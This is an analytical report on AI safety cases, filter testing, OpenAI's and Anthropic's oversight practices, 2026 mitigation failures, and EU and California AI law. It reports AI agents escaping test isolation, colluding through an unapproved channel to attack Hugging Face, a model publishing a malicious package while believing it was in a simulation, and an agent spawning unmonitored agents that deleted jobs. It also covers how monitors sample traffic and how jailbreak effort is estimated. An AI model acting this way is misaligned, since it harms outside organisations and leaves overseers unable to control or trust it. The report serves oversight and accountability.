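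The second check also has to be tested on enough of the requests that the filter missed. If it catches all 60, the company can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 5% of such requests. If the testers had tried only 500 requests and the filter had missed five, a second check that caught all five could still be missing up to 45%. A test of 500 requests might be large enough to support a claim about the filter but far too small to support one about the two together.

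Two checks can fail together for reasons unrelated to any request. For example, both may run on one server, and the model may keep answering when that server stops. Staff can test this by switching the server off and seeing whether the answers stop. Each of these tests provides evidence that a miss rate does not, so a safety case that relies on two checks should include separate claims about coverage and independence, each with its own evidence.

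### From test results to a risk estimate

Even if the miss rate is correct, the developer still has to explain how it relates to the chance of a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case template for placing test evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument to connect the evidence to the claim.

The effort an attacker needs is a more useful measure here than a miss rate, because attackers can keep rewording a question until one version gets through. The hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses this measure to argue that its model does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set threshold. It hires people to attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to evade them. It then enters that estimate in an "uplift model", which calculates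 how many people the extra effort would discourage and how much risk remains.

In an invented version of the calculation, 100 people a year want help with a biological attack. Without safeguards, the model would raise each person's chance of causing one by 0.01 percentage points, so together they would add about 1% to the yearly risk. The project requires 50 useful answers, and the testers need ten hours on average to get each one past the filter. That comes to 500 hours of extra work. If only five of the 100 people would persist that long, the added risk is

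5 × 0.01% = 0.05% per year

which is below a threshold of 0.1%.

Then somebody publishes a trick that cuts the work to one hour per answer, or 50 hours in total. If 40 people would persist that long, the added risk rises to 0.4% and the release no longer meets its threshold, although the model and the filter haven't changed. A developer that keeps testing can update the estimate throughout the life of the release. The example case assumes that the developer needs a month to notice a growing risk and reduce it, though the month is arbitrary and a real developer might need more or less time. Any delay means that the developer has to act on a forecast, while the risk is still below the threshold.

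The numbers about the attackers are the least well supported. Testers can measure the ten hours, but they can't run an experiment to find out how many would-be mass murderers give up after 500 hours. If 15 people would persist instead of five, the added risk is 0.15% and the release fails. A reviewer can at least see from the calculation that the result depends on this number.

### The Nimrod safety case

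A safety case can contain all the right entries and still be worthless if nobody resolves the problems they reveal. The best-known example is the Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had most probably escaped and ignited on a very hot air pipe.

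BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence, with a second company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified" when it handed over its reports in 2004, and had given the ministry the impression that the work was complete. BAE Systems had not properly assessed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, and the ministry's team later classified that hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ had supported the work without checking it properly.

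According to the review, nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed. An AI company whose filter has had no known failures could easily make the same assumption, especially if it has never looked for requests that the filter missed.

The hazard log was the most useful part of the document, because anyone who counted its open entries could have seen that the analysis was unfinished. In the filter's record, an entry such as "phone app: not yet tested" would serve the same purpose, as long as the company can't mark the whole claim complete while that entry is open. The approver should therefore see the unresolved entries before the conclusion, and nobody should be able to close one without evidence.

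### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias because their aim is to show that a system is safe. People with that aim will look for evidence of safety and tend to overlook or explain away evidence against it, even if they are honest. Engineers who analyse hazards have the opposite aim of finding out how the system could cause harm.

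For example, a team assigned to support the 1.5% limit might write test requests that resemble the filter's training examples, because those are the disguises the team knows. The filter would do well on them, and every number in the record would be accurate.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a related complaint. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that his criticism fits AI researchers' versions of safety cases better than it fits the original method. They are probably right about the method as its textbooks describe it, but the Nimrod safety case came from an industry that knew those textbooks, so the method itself doesn't prevent the problem.

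One remedy, which Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024, is for reviewers to consider "risk cases" alongside safety cases. A second team would make the strongest argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence has already examined and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. But Haddon-Cave also recommended "risk cases", by which he meant safety cases under a new name that would keep attention on risk. If the ministry rejected that version, its decision has little bearing on a proposal for two opposing teams.

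If the opposing team has less time, less access or worse career prospects than the first team, its argument will be weaker for reasons unrelated to the system's safety. It may also share the first team's blind spots.

Outside review helps with the problem of careers, but QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that hiring a reviewer is not enough. The reviewer has to repeat some of the tests, or at least inspect the raw results. Monitoring after release can catch what both the company and the reviewer missed, but only if somebody keeps using the safety case. Feakins and colleagues note that critics in the field have long complained about safety case "shelf-ware", documents that nobody opens again.

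### What OpenAI wants on paper before training continues

OpenAI has adopted versions of all these remedies, starting with training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, often with access to software tools. A model can do harm during such training, before anyone has decided to release it, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they attacked another company from inside a test.

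OpenAI does not claim to have full safety cases yet. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment.

The documentation should cover three kinds of protection. The first is alignment training, meant to make the model behave as its developers intend. Staff and automated systems check the training data for tasks that reward cheating, and the company tracks whether the model recognises when it is being tested. If it does, good test results are weaker evidence. The second is containment, or running the model in a closed environment. OpenAI recommends using partly trained versions of the model to attack that environment, including every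 service the model could touch, to find the gaps. The third is live monitoring, with an alert that can pause the run automatically. OpenAI also recommends keeping records of what the agents did that nobody can edit later.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes who must examine the documents. Another staff member looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check that the argument is valid. If someone discovers a flaw that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect. At the time, OpenAI was still introducing these practices internally.

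The dissent is close to a risk case, and the pause plan corresponds to the withdrawal entry in the filter's record. The vetoes are most useful if their holders have different sources of information, because an error in a shared summary of the monitoring results could mislead them all.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good list that would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice if it carried them out fully. But he doubts that all of it together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power to stop a run does not sit at one level of management. And he wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That would help with verification as well, since blocked attempts show how often the company depends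 on the safeguard.

OpenAI wants its monitoring to have high recall, meaning it catches most of the misbehaviour it sees. As with the filter, recall doesn't measure how much activity the monitoring sees. OpenAI had specified that fairly precisely in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For models at least as capable as Sol, the monitoring requirement applied to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For the more capable Astra, it covered all use with tools. An alert should go out within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of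 the activity it covers, so the company has a financial reason to keep the coverage narrow.

### Reviews at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the approach beyond training. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and external release. Before moving to the next stage, a model needs a safety review, which considers whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. During research, OpenAI depends more on closed environments and monitoring because it is less sure how the model will behave. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gets wider access.

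This answers part of the criticism that AI safety cases come too late and only justify a finished model. It also means that evidence from one stage does not automatically apply to the next. A monitor that worked in a closed environment may miss things once employees connect the model to their messages and code, so it needs retesting.

OpenAI uses several layers so that it depends less on any one of them. It also says that monitoring works better when a model writes out its intentions in its reasoning, such as an intention to cheat. These points are in some tension because if training produced a model that cheats and leaves this out of its reasoning, that failure of alignment would also weaken monitoring. The company says it measures how easy its models are to monitor, which is the kind of evidence needed to support a claim that the layers are independent.

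OpenAI monitors its frontier models in "most" internal and external settings, and in all internal settings where they use tools. It is unclear from this how much external traffic is left out. Coverage is easier to check within the research systems because they use a central service called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. The software that runs the models needs approval from Control Room before it produces an answer, and a stop order takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests until it is working again. At the time of the report, this applied to frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also continually checks for models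 being run outside the system. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model got around its network restrictions in September.

It is less clear who signs off on a stage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The November account says only that the group and the committee "may" be involved in the stage reviews, and gives no rule for when they must be.

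In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four organisations that test or study AI systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Depending on the assessment, the organisations can access unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, not just a finished document.

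In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo's description of its publication terms, which affect how much the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

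David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left, doubts that better rules are enough. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports his view that the problem is a culture of rushing from one launch to the next, and that AI companies need the redundancy of nuclear plants and busy airports. Haddon-Cave's findings about the Nimrod partly support him, since the people who wrote and approved that safety case already had rules to follow. Time pressure also matters for the filter's record, because its withdrawal rule requires new tests for every new version of the model. A company that releases a version every month has to repeat the tests every month or break the rule.

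OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a shared standard. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model exceeds a set level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether the company can still monitor its models. The level would depend partly on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own scores for this, but outsiders can't verify them, so a company could delay having to prove its safeguards by understating its scores. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standard.

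## Mitigation found missing or ineffective in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that several protections had been missing or failing for weeks or months before the company acted. Three cases are documented well enough to compare the company's claims with what was true.

### Eleven months without the biology filters

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report listed the safeguards against people using its more capable models for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Filters called classifiers checked conversations in real time. Outsiders could earn a reward for getting past them, and staff vetted any user the company exempted from them. Anthropic rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible" and described the report as an assessment of its activities as a whole.

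One part of those activities had no working classifiers. AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, then train on the ratings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August Risk Report disclosed that blocking classifiers had not run on any of Anthropic's contractor traffic from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

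The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached Anthropic's reviewers. Vetting should have made up for this, as Anthropic had planned in October 2024 to examine the trustworthiness and purpose of any partner for whom it adjusted the filters. But outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many of those vendors could not have screened out even attackers with few resources. It thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

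Blocking, review and proper vetting were therefore all missing for the same people. A safety case that treated them as independent layers would have been badly wrong, however well the classifiers performed in tests. The reward scheme could not reliably have exposed the gap, because it measures how hard the classifiers are to get past where they run. Comparing the number of requests answered with the number filtered would have exposed it at once.

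As far as published accounts show, Anthropic found the gap itself, after eleven months. In April 2026, an outside tip alerted it to another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. These models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The contractors could access it for about two weeks without biology classifiers. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

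Anthropic then used another of its models to search the contractors' messages for harmful biology. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming exercises. They found no clear attempts at misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served good or bad purposes.

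This is decent evidence about the 62 and weaker evidence about the rest. Anthropic says that a red-teaming job would have suited an attacker, so an attacker could most easily have hidden among the red-teaming transcripts. If staff drew the 30 from the 378, and ten of the 378 were malicious, the chance of missing all ten was more than 40%. The result also depends on how many harmful conversations the searching model missed.

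Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and a weapons project would need help over weeks. thezvi disagrees with the general reasoning because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems that a single good answer could solve. Short conversations make misuse less likely but don't rule it out.

The August report raised February's rating for known kinds of weapons from "very low" to "low". It acknowledged that the February report had not considered the contractor platforms, despite claiming to cover the whole company. Anthropic also said that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. That is a sensible reason to raise the rating even if nobody misused the gap, because the old rating depended on the company knowing where its filters were running.

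The gap also affected more than one release, since Anthropic launched several models during those eleven months. A separate safety case for each could have relied on the same false premise about coverage.

### Tests that reached real organisations

AI companies measure how well a model can hack by giving it targets to attack inside a closed environment. They often switch off the model's safeguards for these tests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The tests are safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

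In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations during tests that were supposed to be isolated. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, published a letter criticising the company's reply to his request for details. By Anthropic's account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

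Casar's inference that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught the incidents goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since a later routine review might have found them. But three months is long enough to conclude that nobody was effectively checking whether the tests stayed isolated. Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reading them. According to his letter, Anthropic had not answered an earlier version of the question.

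In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model correctly recognized in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the environment were real, but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The model's restraint is supposed to be a further protection if isolation fails, but here it depended on whether the model believed the test was isolated, so both protections failed together.

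Anthropic told Casar that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the behaviour. That may be true, but the tests ran without those safeguards. Casar also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim while the company withholds the logs.

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that models had exploited configuration mistakes in the company's test environments, but that none had compromised an outside system. Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and began asking unreleased models to try to escape, so that it could fix any weaknesses they found. It also paused some of the riskier training on unreleased models for several weeks while it built new monitoring.

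The initial review covered 141,006 runs. On 2 September, Casar asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three serious incidents known by then were the only ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search brought the total to four, all in tests that one outside partner had built.

The Next Web had also reported in the summer that breaches at three AI companies involved a single vendor. If that vendor is the same partner, the breaches are a real example of a common-cause failure across companies, like the hypothetical filter shared by twelve releases. Each company could have reviewed its own models carefully and still depended on the same faulty test environment. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

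Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it said its arguments probably still supported "very low". A review included in the report says senior staff disagreed about the change.

Those arguments rely heavily on monitoring. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably have to attempt harmful actions several times, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt. thezvi replies that the company failed to notice its models attacking real websites. This is a strong objection, although attacks are harder to spot in a hacking test, where the model is told to attack, than in ordinary office work.

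The monitor also read only 0.2% of the type of internal traffic where all the incidents behind the higher rating happened, according to ai.rud.is. A monitor sampling at that rate would have about an 18% chance of reading at least one request from an incident that involved 100 separate requests. Anthropic monitored its most common coding agents much more closely, checking a quarter of their potentially consequential actions.

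### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had a more serious failure of isolation in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately in a closed environment. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

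The isolation had begun to fail weeks before the attack of 11 to 13 July. According to Casar, OpenAI's report acknowledges that an internal team noticed the unauthorised communication in late May, but that nobody escalated its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

In Anthropic's cases, the warning was missing or nobody was looking for it, whereas at OpenAI somebody saw the warning but it did not lead to action. More monitoring alone would not have solved OpenAI's problem. The staff who noticed the messages also needed a rule on whom to inform, and someone had to be responsible for stopping the test.

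METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. If so, they did not need a hostile goal to attack Hugging Face, and a safety case that relied on the absence of such goals would have missed this risk.

OpenAI responded mostly with operational changes. It quarantined the research model at the centre of the incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. The training guidelines it published in September do not rely on a closed environment alone. Another model got around its network restrictions that month, which is further reason not to rely only on containment.

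### Who checked, and what they could see

The people who examined these companies had very different access:

| Who checked | What they could examine | What limited the check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, after the filter gap | The contractors' messages | The classifiers' flags no longer existed, because nobody had recorded them |
| A METR staff member, early in 2026 | Anthropic's internal monitoring, for three weeks | The exercise ended before the first known test incident in April |
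| METR, on the February Risk Report | The section on automated research | The biology filters were in another section |
| The UK AI Security Institute, in July | Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards and with internet access | The tests could not measure what those safeguards would have stopped |
| Casar | Anthropic's written answers | Anthropic did not release the logs |

The monitoring exercise found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, some of which it has since fixed. Anthropic says that none was as severe as those it already knew about. As thezvi points out, this is less reassuring than it sounds because the company already knew of worse ones. The public version of the August report omits the details of those weaknesses so that future models can't learn them from their training data. This is a good reason for secrecy, but readers have to trust Anthropic's judgement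 of how much the weaknesses matter.

METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and expected Anthropic to change the published text as a result, so outside review can improve a safety document. But METR's task did not cover contractors or biology filters, so it had no reason to ask about them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request a wider review only on 29 April 2026, after eleven months of unfiltered traffic.

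The UK institute deliberately gave the models internet access, so its work is evidence of how models behave once they have that access, rather than of whether isolation fails. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models in late July. In ten runs, or about 8%, a model took unauthorised action against real targets. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from an OpenAI model whose cyber filters were off. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its August rating, so the government testers knew more about these runs than the developer did.

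Anthropic also gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to check the draft report for omissions and misleading statements. The Next Web reports that the 24-minute review found the text candid and largely faithful, but called one part more reassuring than the full record supported. The review also criticised the company for entirely removing an incident that it rated among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic accepted these criticisms as fair and published them, but did not rewrite the report before publishing it.

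No outside reviewer in the table appears to have had such broad access, which makes the exercise more valuable than its speed suggests. But the developer chose and trained the reviewing model, and a misaligned model would be a poor judge of a report on its own misalignment. The model's review could still help a human reviewer decide where to look, as long as the human can inspect the same records.

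In its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR could work out how many agents took part because their messages had survived. If OpenAI had kept no usable record, even an investigator with full access to its staff would have struggled to count the agents.

### Counting failures that nobody disclosed

We can't estimate how often mitigation fails across the industry from three cases at two companies. The public learns of a failure only if somebody finds it and the company or a victim discloses it. Suppose one company has four gaps, finds three and publishes them all, while another has ten, finds one and stays silent. The first company looks worse although its protections are better.

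thezvi came away from the August report with a moderately better view of Anthropic, because he had expected mistakes at least this bad and had not expected the company to publish so many. He adds that this would change if Anthropic had held back the worst of them. The removed incident is a reason for some caution, though Anthropic at least let readers know that it existed.

Disclosing failures is a good sign about a developer's checks. Anthropic searched millions of old transcripts, found embarrassing results and corrected a published rating. According to The Next Web, it published these failures partly to encourage other developers to look for the same gaps, and no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. But these were mostly checks after the fact, so they show that a company can investigate a failure more than that it would notice one.

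The August report describes other failures of this kind. Filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data had not worked for several generations of models. Staff discovered this only when they investigated odd behaviour in a recent model. In another case, an employee's agent started further agents that ran outside monitoring and without the usual permission checks. One of them deleted many computing jobs, which revealed the agents. Anthropic thinks that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

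A company can estimate how many gaps it has not found by having two teams search separately. Suppose its own staff find ten gaps and an outside team finds six, three of which are also on the staff's list. The outside team found three of the staff's ten, or 30%. If its six gaps are also 30% of the total, there are about 20 gaps. The two lists together contain 13, so about seven remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every gap is equally easy to find. If both teams tend to overlook the same gaps, such as a platform missing from everybody's list, the true number would be higher.

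## What AI law requires on aggregate risk and proof of mitigation

Anthropic appears to have found the gap in its biology filters without a regulator's help, although the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already imposed duties on frontier developers. Whether such laws can reveal a missing mitigation, or a rise in the combined risk of many models, depends on whether they cover the risk from one model, one developer or the whole market; what they compare that risk with; whether the developer must document its mitigation; and who checks it.

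### How the EU defines systemic risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on companies whose models have "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" needed for this classification if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is "specific" to those capabilities. The risk must also affect the EU market significantly, either because the models reach many people or because they affect matters such as health, security and fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the models.

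Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the word "specific" makes the definition much narrower than its references to reach and spread suggest. Reach and spread bear on aggregate risk because they determine how many people a flaw affects. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The three authors would prefer a broader reading, but they think the prevailing one treats a risk as systemic only if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. On that reading, if this year's models and last year's were equally helpful to someone making a pathogen, the risk would not be systemic, however high it was.

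This is the moving baseline that lets risk rise in small steps. It matters less for four dangers that the EU's Code of Practice names, because companies that sign the Code have to assess them for every covered model: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For other harms, such as large-scale discrimination, the narrow reading could determine whether anyone assesses them at all. Hacker and colleagues also point out that a model can drop out of the systemic category when better models appear, even if its use and risk have not changed.

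Hacker and colleagues propose a broader account of systemic risk with four levels. At the simplest level, one model is so widely used that its errors appear in hiring, lending and many other areas at once. The next level, multi-model risk, covers models that fail together, for instance because their training data or designs are similar. This level is closest to the example of twelve releases with one filter. The other two levels concern AI built into large online platforms and into institutions such as the police. Hacker and colleagues take much of this from finance, where the standard definitions describe the breakdown of a whole system. They think it is a mistake to define systemic risk by what single models can do.

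They think another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does better. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks, including those to elections, public health and children. It applies whether or not their technology is advanced, which removes the comparison with less advanced products. But each platform still assesses its own service, so the law would not by itself produce an estimate for several platforms together.

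### One report for each model

The safety chapter of the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) sets out most of the details of the AI Act's safety duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the act.

A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report before releasing a covered model. The report describes the model, its risks and its mitigations, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The signatory has to judge each kind of risk and the model's overall risk, and leave a safety margin for errors.

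The Code's requirement to judge a model's overall risk goes further than Anthropic's February Risk Report, which rated four threats separately and gave no combined figure. If a model carries a yearly risk of 0.1% from each of four threats, the signatory has to consider whether up to 0.4% is acceptable. But if the signatory has five such models in use, the Code does not require it to consider whether up to 2% is acceptable. The Code includes interactions with other AI models among the sources of risk, so a careful company could test how its model behaves alongside others, but it would not have to add up their risks.

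The Code is fairly strict about documentation. Signatories accept that they will often need methods that are at least "the state of the art", unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. They also recognise the importance of continually assessing whether their mitigations work. They update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if they have reason to think their justification no longer holds. A company that discovered a flaw in its filter would therefore have to update any report that relied on that filter.

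However, someone has to find the gap first. Signatories must use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, but these evaluators test the model itself. An evaluator using an ordinary account would have found Anthropic's biology filters working, because the gap affected only the contractors' platforms. The evaluator would have needed a list of every route to the model, and the records for each, to find it.

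### Models that are "similarly safe"

A signatory can also avoid the outside evaluation in two cases, according to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first is when the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The second is when its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, which the company shows partly by comparing the two models' benchmark scores. The company also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report if the model is "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

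The exemption spares companies work that would probably produce little new information. If a company retrains a model to write better poetry and nothing else changes, a second full evaluation might produce the same results as the first. Requiring a reference model that already complies also makes it harder for risk to increase gradually over a long chain of comparisons.

But the comparison is between individual models and doesn't account for how many there are. If the reference model has a yearly risk of 0.05% and the company adds nine equally safe models and keeps all ten in use, the total could be as high as 0.5%. The exemption also favours models that are likely to fail together. A new model with the same design and filter as the reference is the easiest to call similarly safe, but any flaw that the evaluators missed in the first will probably be in the second too. A regulator worried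 about common-cause failure might want to do the opposite and require an extra test for each additional model that relies on the same filter.

### One company's document for two legal systems

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the EU Code and California's SB 53. In it, OpenAI promises a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might fail. OpenAI also says it will not release a model whose remaining risk is too high.

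One of OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline predates ChatGPT, a new model cannot appear harmless just because it adds little to what earlier chatbots from OpenAI or its rivals offered. Few baselines in AI policy account as well for risk that grows gradually over many releases.

The framework is weaker on harm that builds up over time. It defines systemic risk partly by California's measure, a large number of deaths or a large amount of damage from a single incident. Among the dangers it lists, many small effects matter most for harmful manipulation, since an influence campaign may shift each reader's opinion only slightly. OpenAI calls its approach to this danger "exploratory" and relies mainly on monitoring after release. Monitoring is a reasonable way to look for slow effects,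 but the framework sets no threshold for when the accumulated effect is too large.

### What the Commission can check

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a company to add mitigation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

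The Commission could use these powers to ask a developer how many requests its model answered and how many its filter checked. Comparing the two numbers would have exposed Anthropic's gap. But the Commission has no duty to ask every developer, and a company that doesn't expect to be asked has less reason to keep the records.

The AI Office also receives Model Reports from competing companies, so it may be better placed than anyone else to notice that several of them rely on the same supplier. Neither the act nor the Code requires it to look for this or to estimate the total risk.

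### What California's SB 53 leaves uncounted

SB 53 applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. It places extra duties on developers with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars, which must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk, apply mitigations and use outside assessors. They must also publish a report for each new or substantially modified model.

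*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than one billion dollars in damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading the control of its developer or user.

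Under definitions such as Meta's, two companies could each blame the other's model. The phrase "materially contribute" closes this gap, because two models that each supplied half of a recipe could both have contributed materially.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that adds up across separate incidents, though. If a model's advice leads to one poisoning that kills 51 people, the harm is large enough to count, but 60 separate poisonings that kill one person each would not reach the limit, even though more people die. It is also unclear where one incident ends. Malicious software that spreads from one hospital to forty others over a month might be one incident or many, and the law could treat the same damage differently depending on how the incidents are counted.

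SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A company therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model gives it too. This makes the rule stricter than the competitor clauses in some companies' own policies.

The exclusion's scope depends on how a reviewer applies it. Suppose a model gives a user 50 answers that each appear in some scientific paper, removes the errors and puts the answers in the right order. A reviewer who checked the answers one at a time might exclude them all, even though nobody has published the complete procedure. The baseline can also change. If somebody posts a model's answer on a website, the next company could argue that the information is now available from an ordinary public source.

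The law also omits smaller models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below the training threshold, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A total that included only covered models would miss them. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report annually on whether to change the definitions. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, so it could recommend a test that depends on more than training.

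The law comes closest to covering several models together in its rules on internal use. These require large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers send the summaries every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. A summary can cover all of a developer's internal models, but the law does not require the office to combine different developers' summaries into one estimate.

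### A ban on misleading statements

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, and it bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to one million dollars for a violation.

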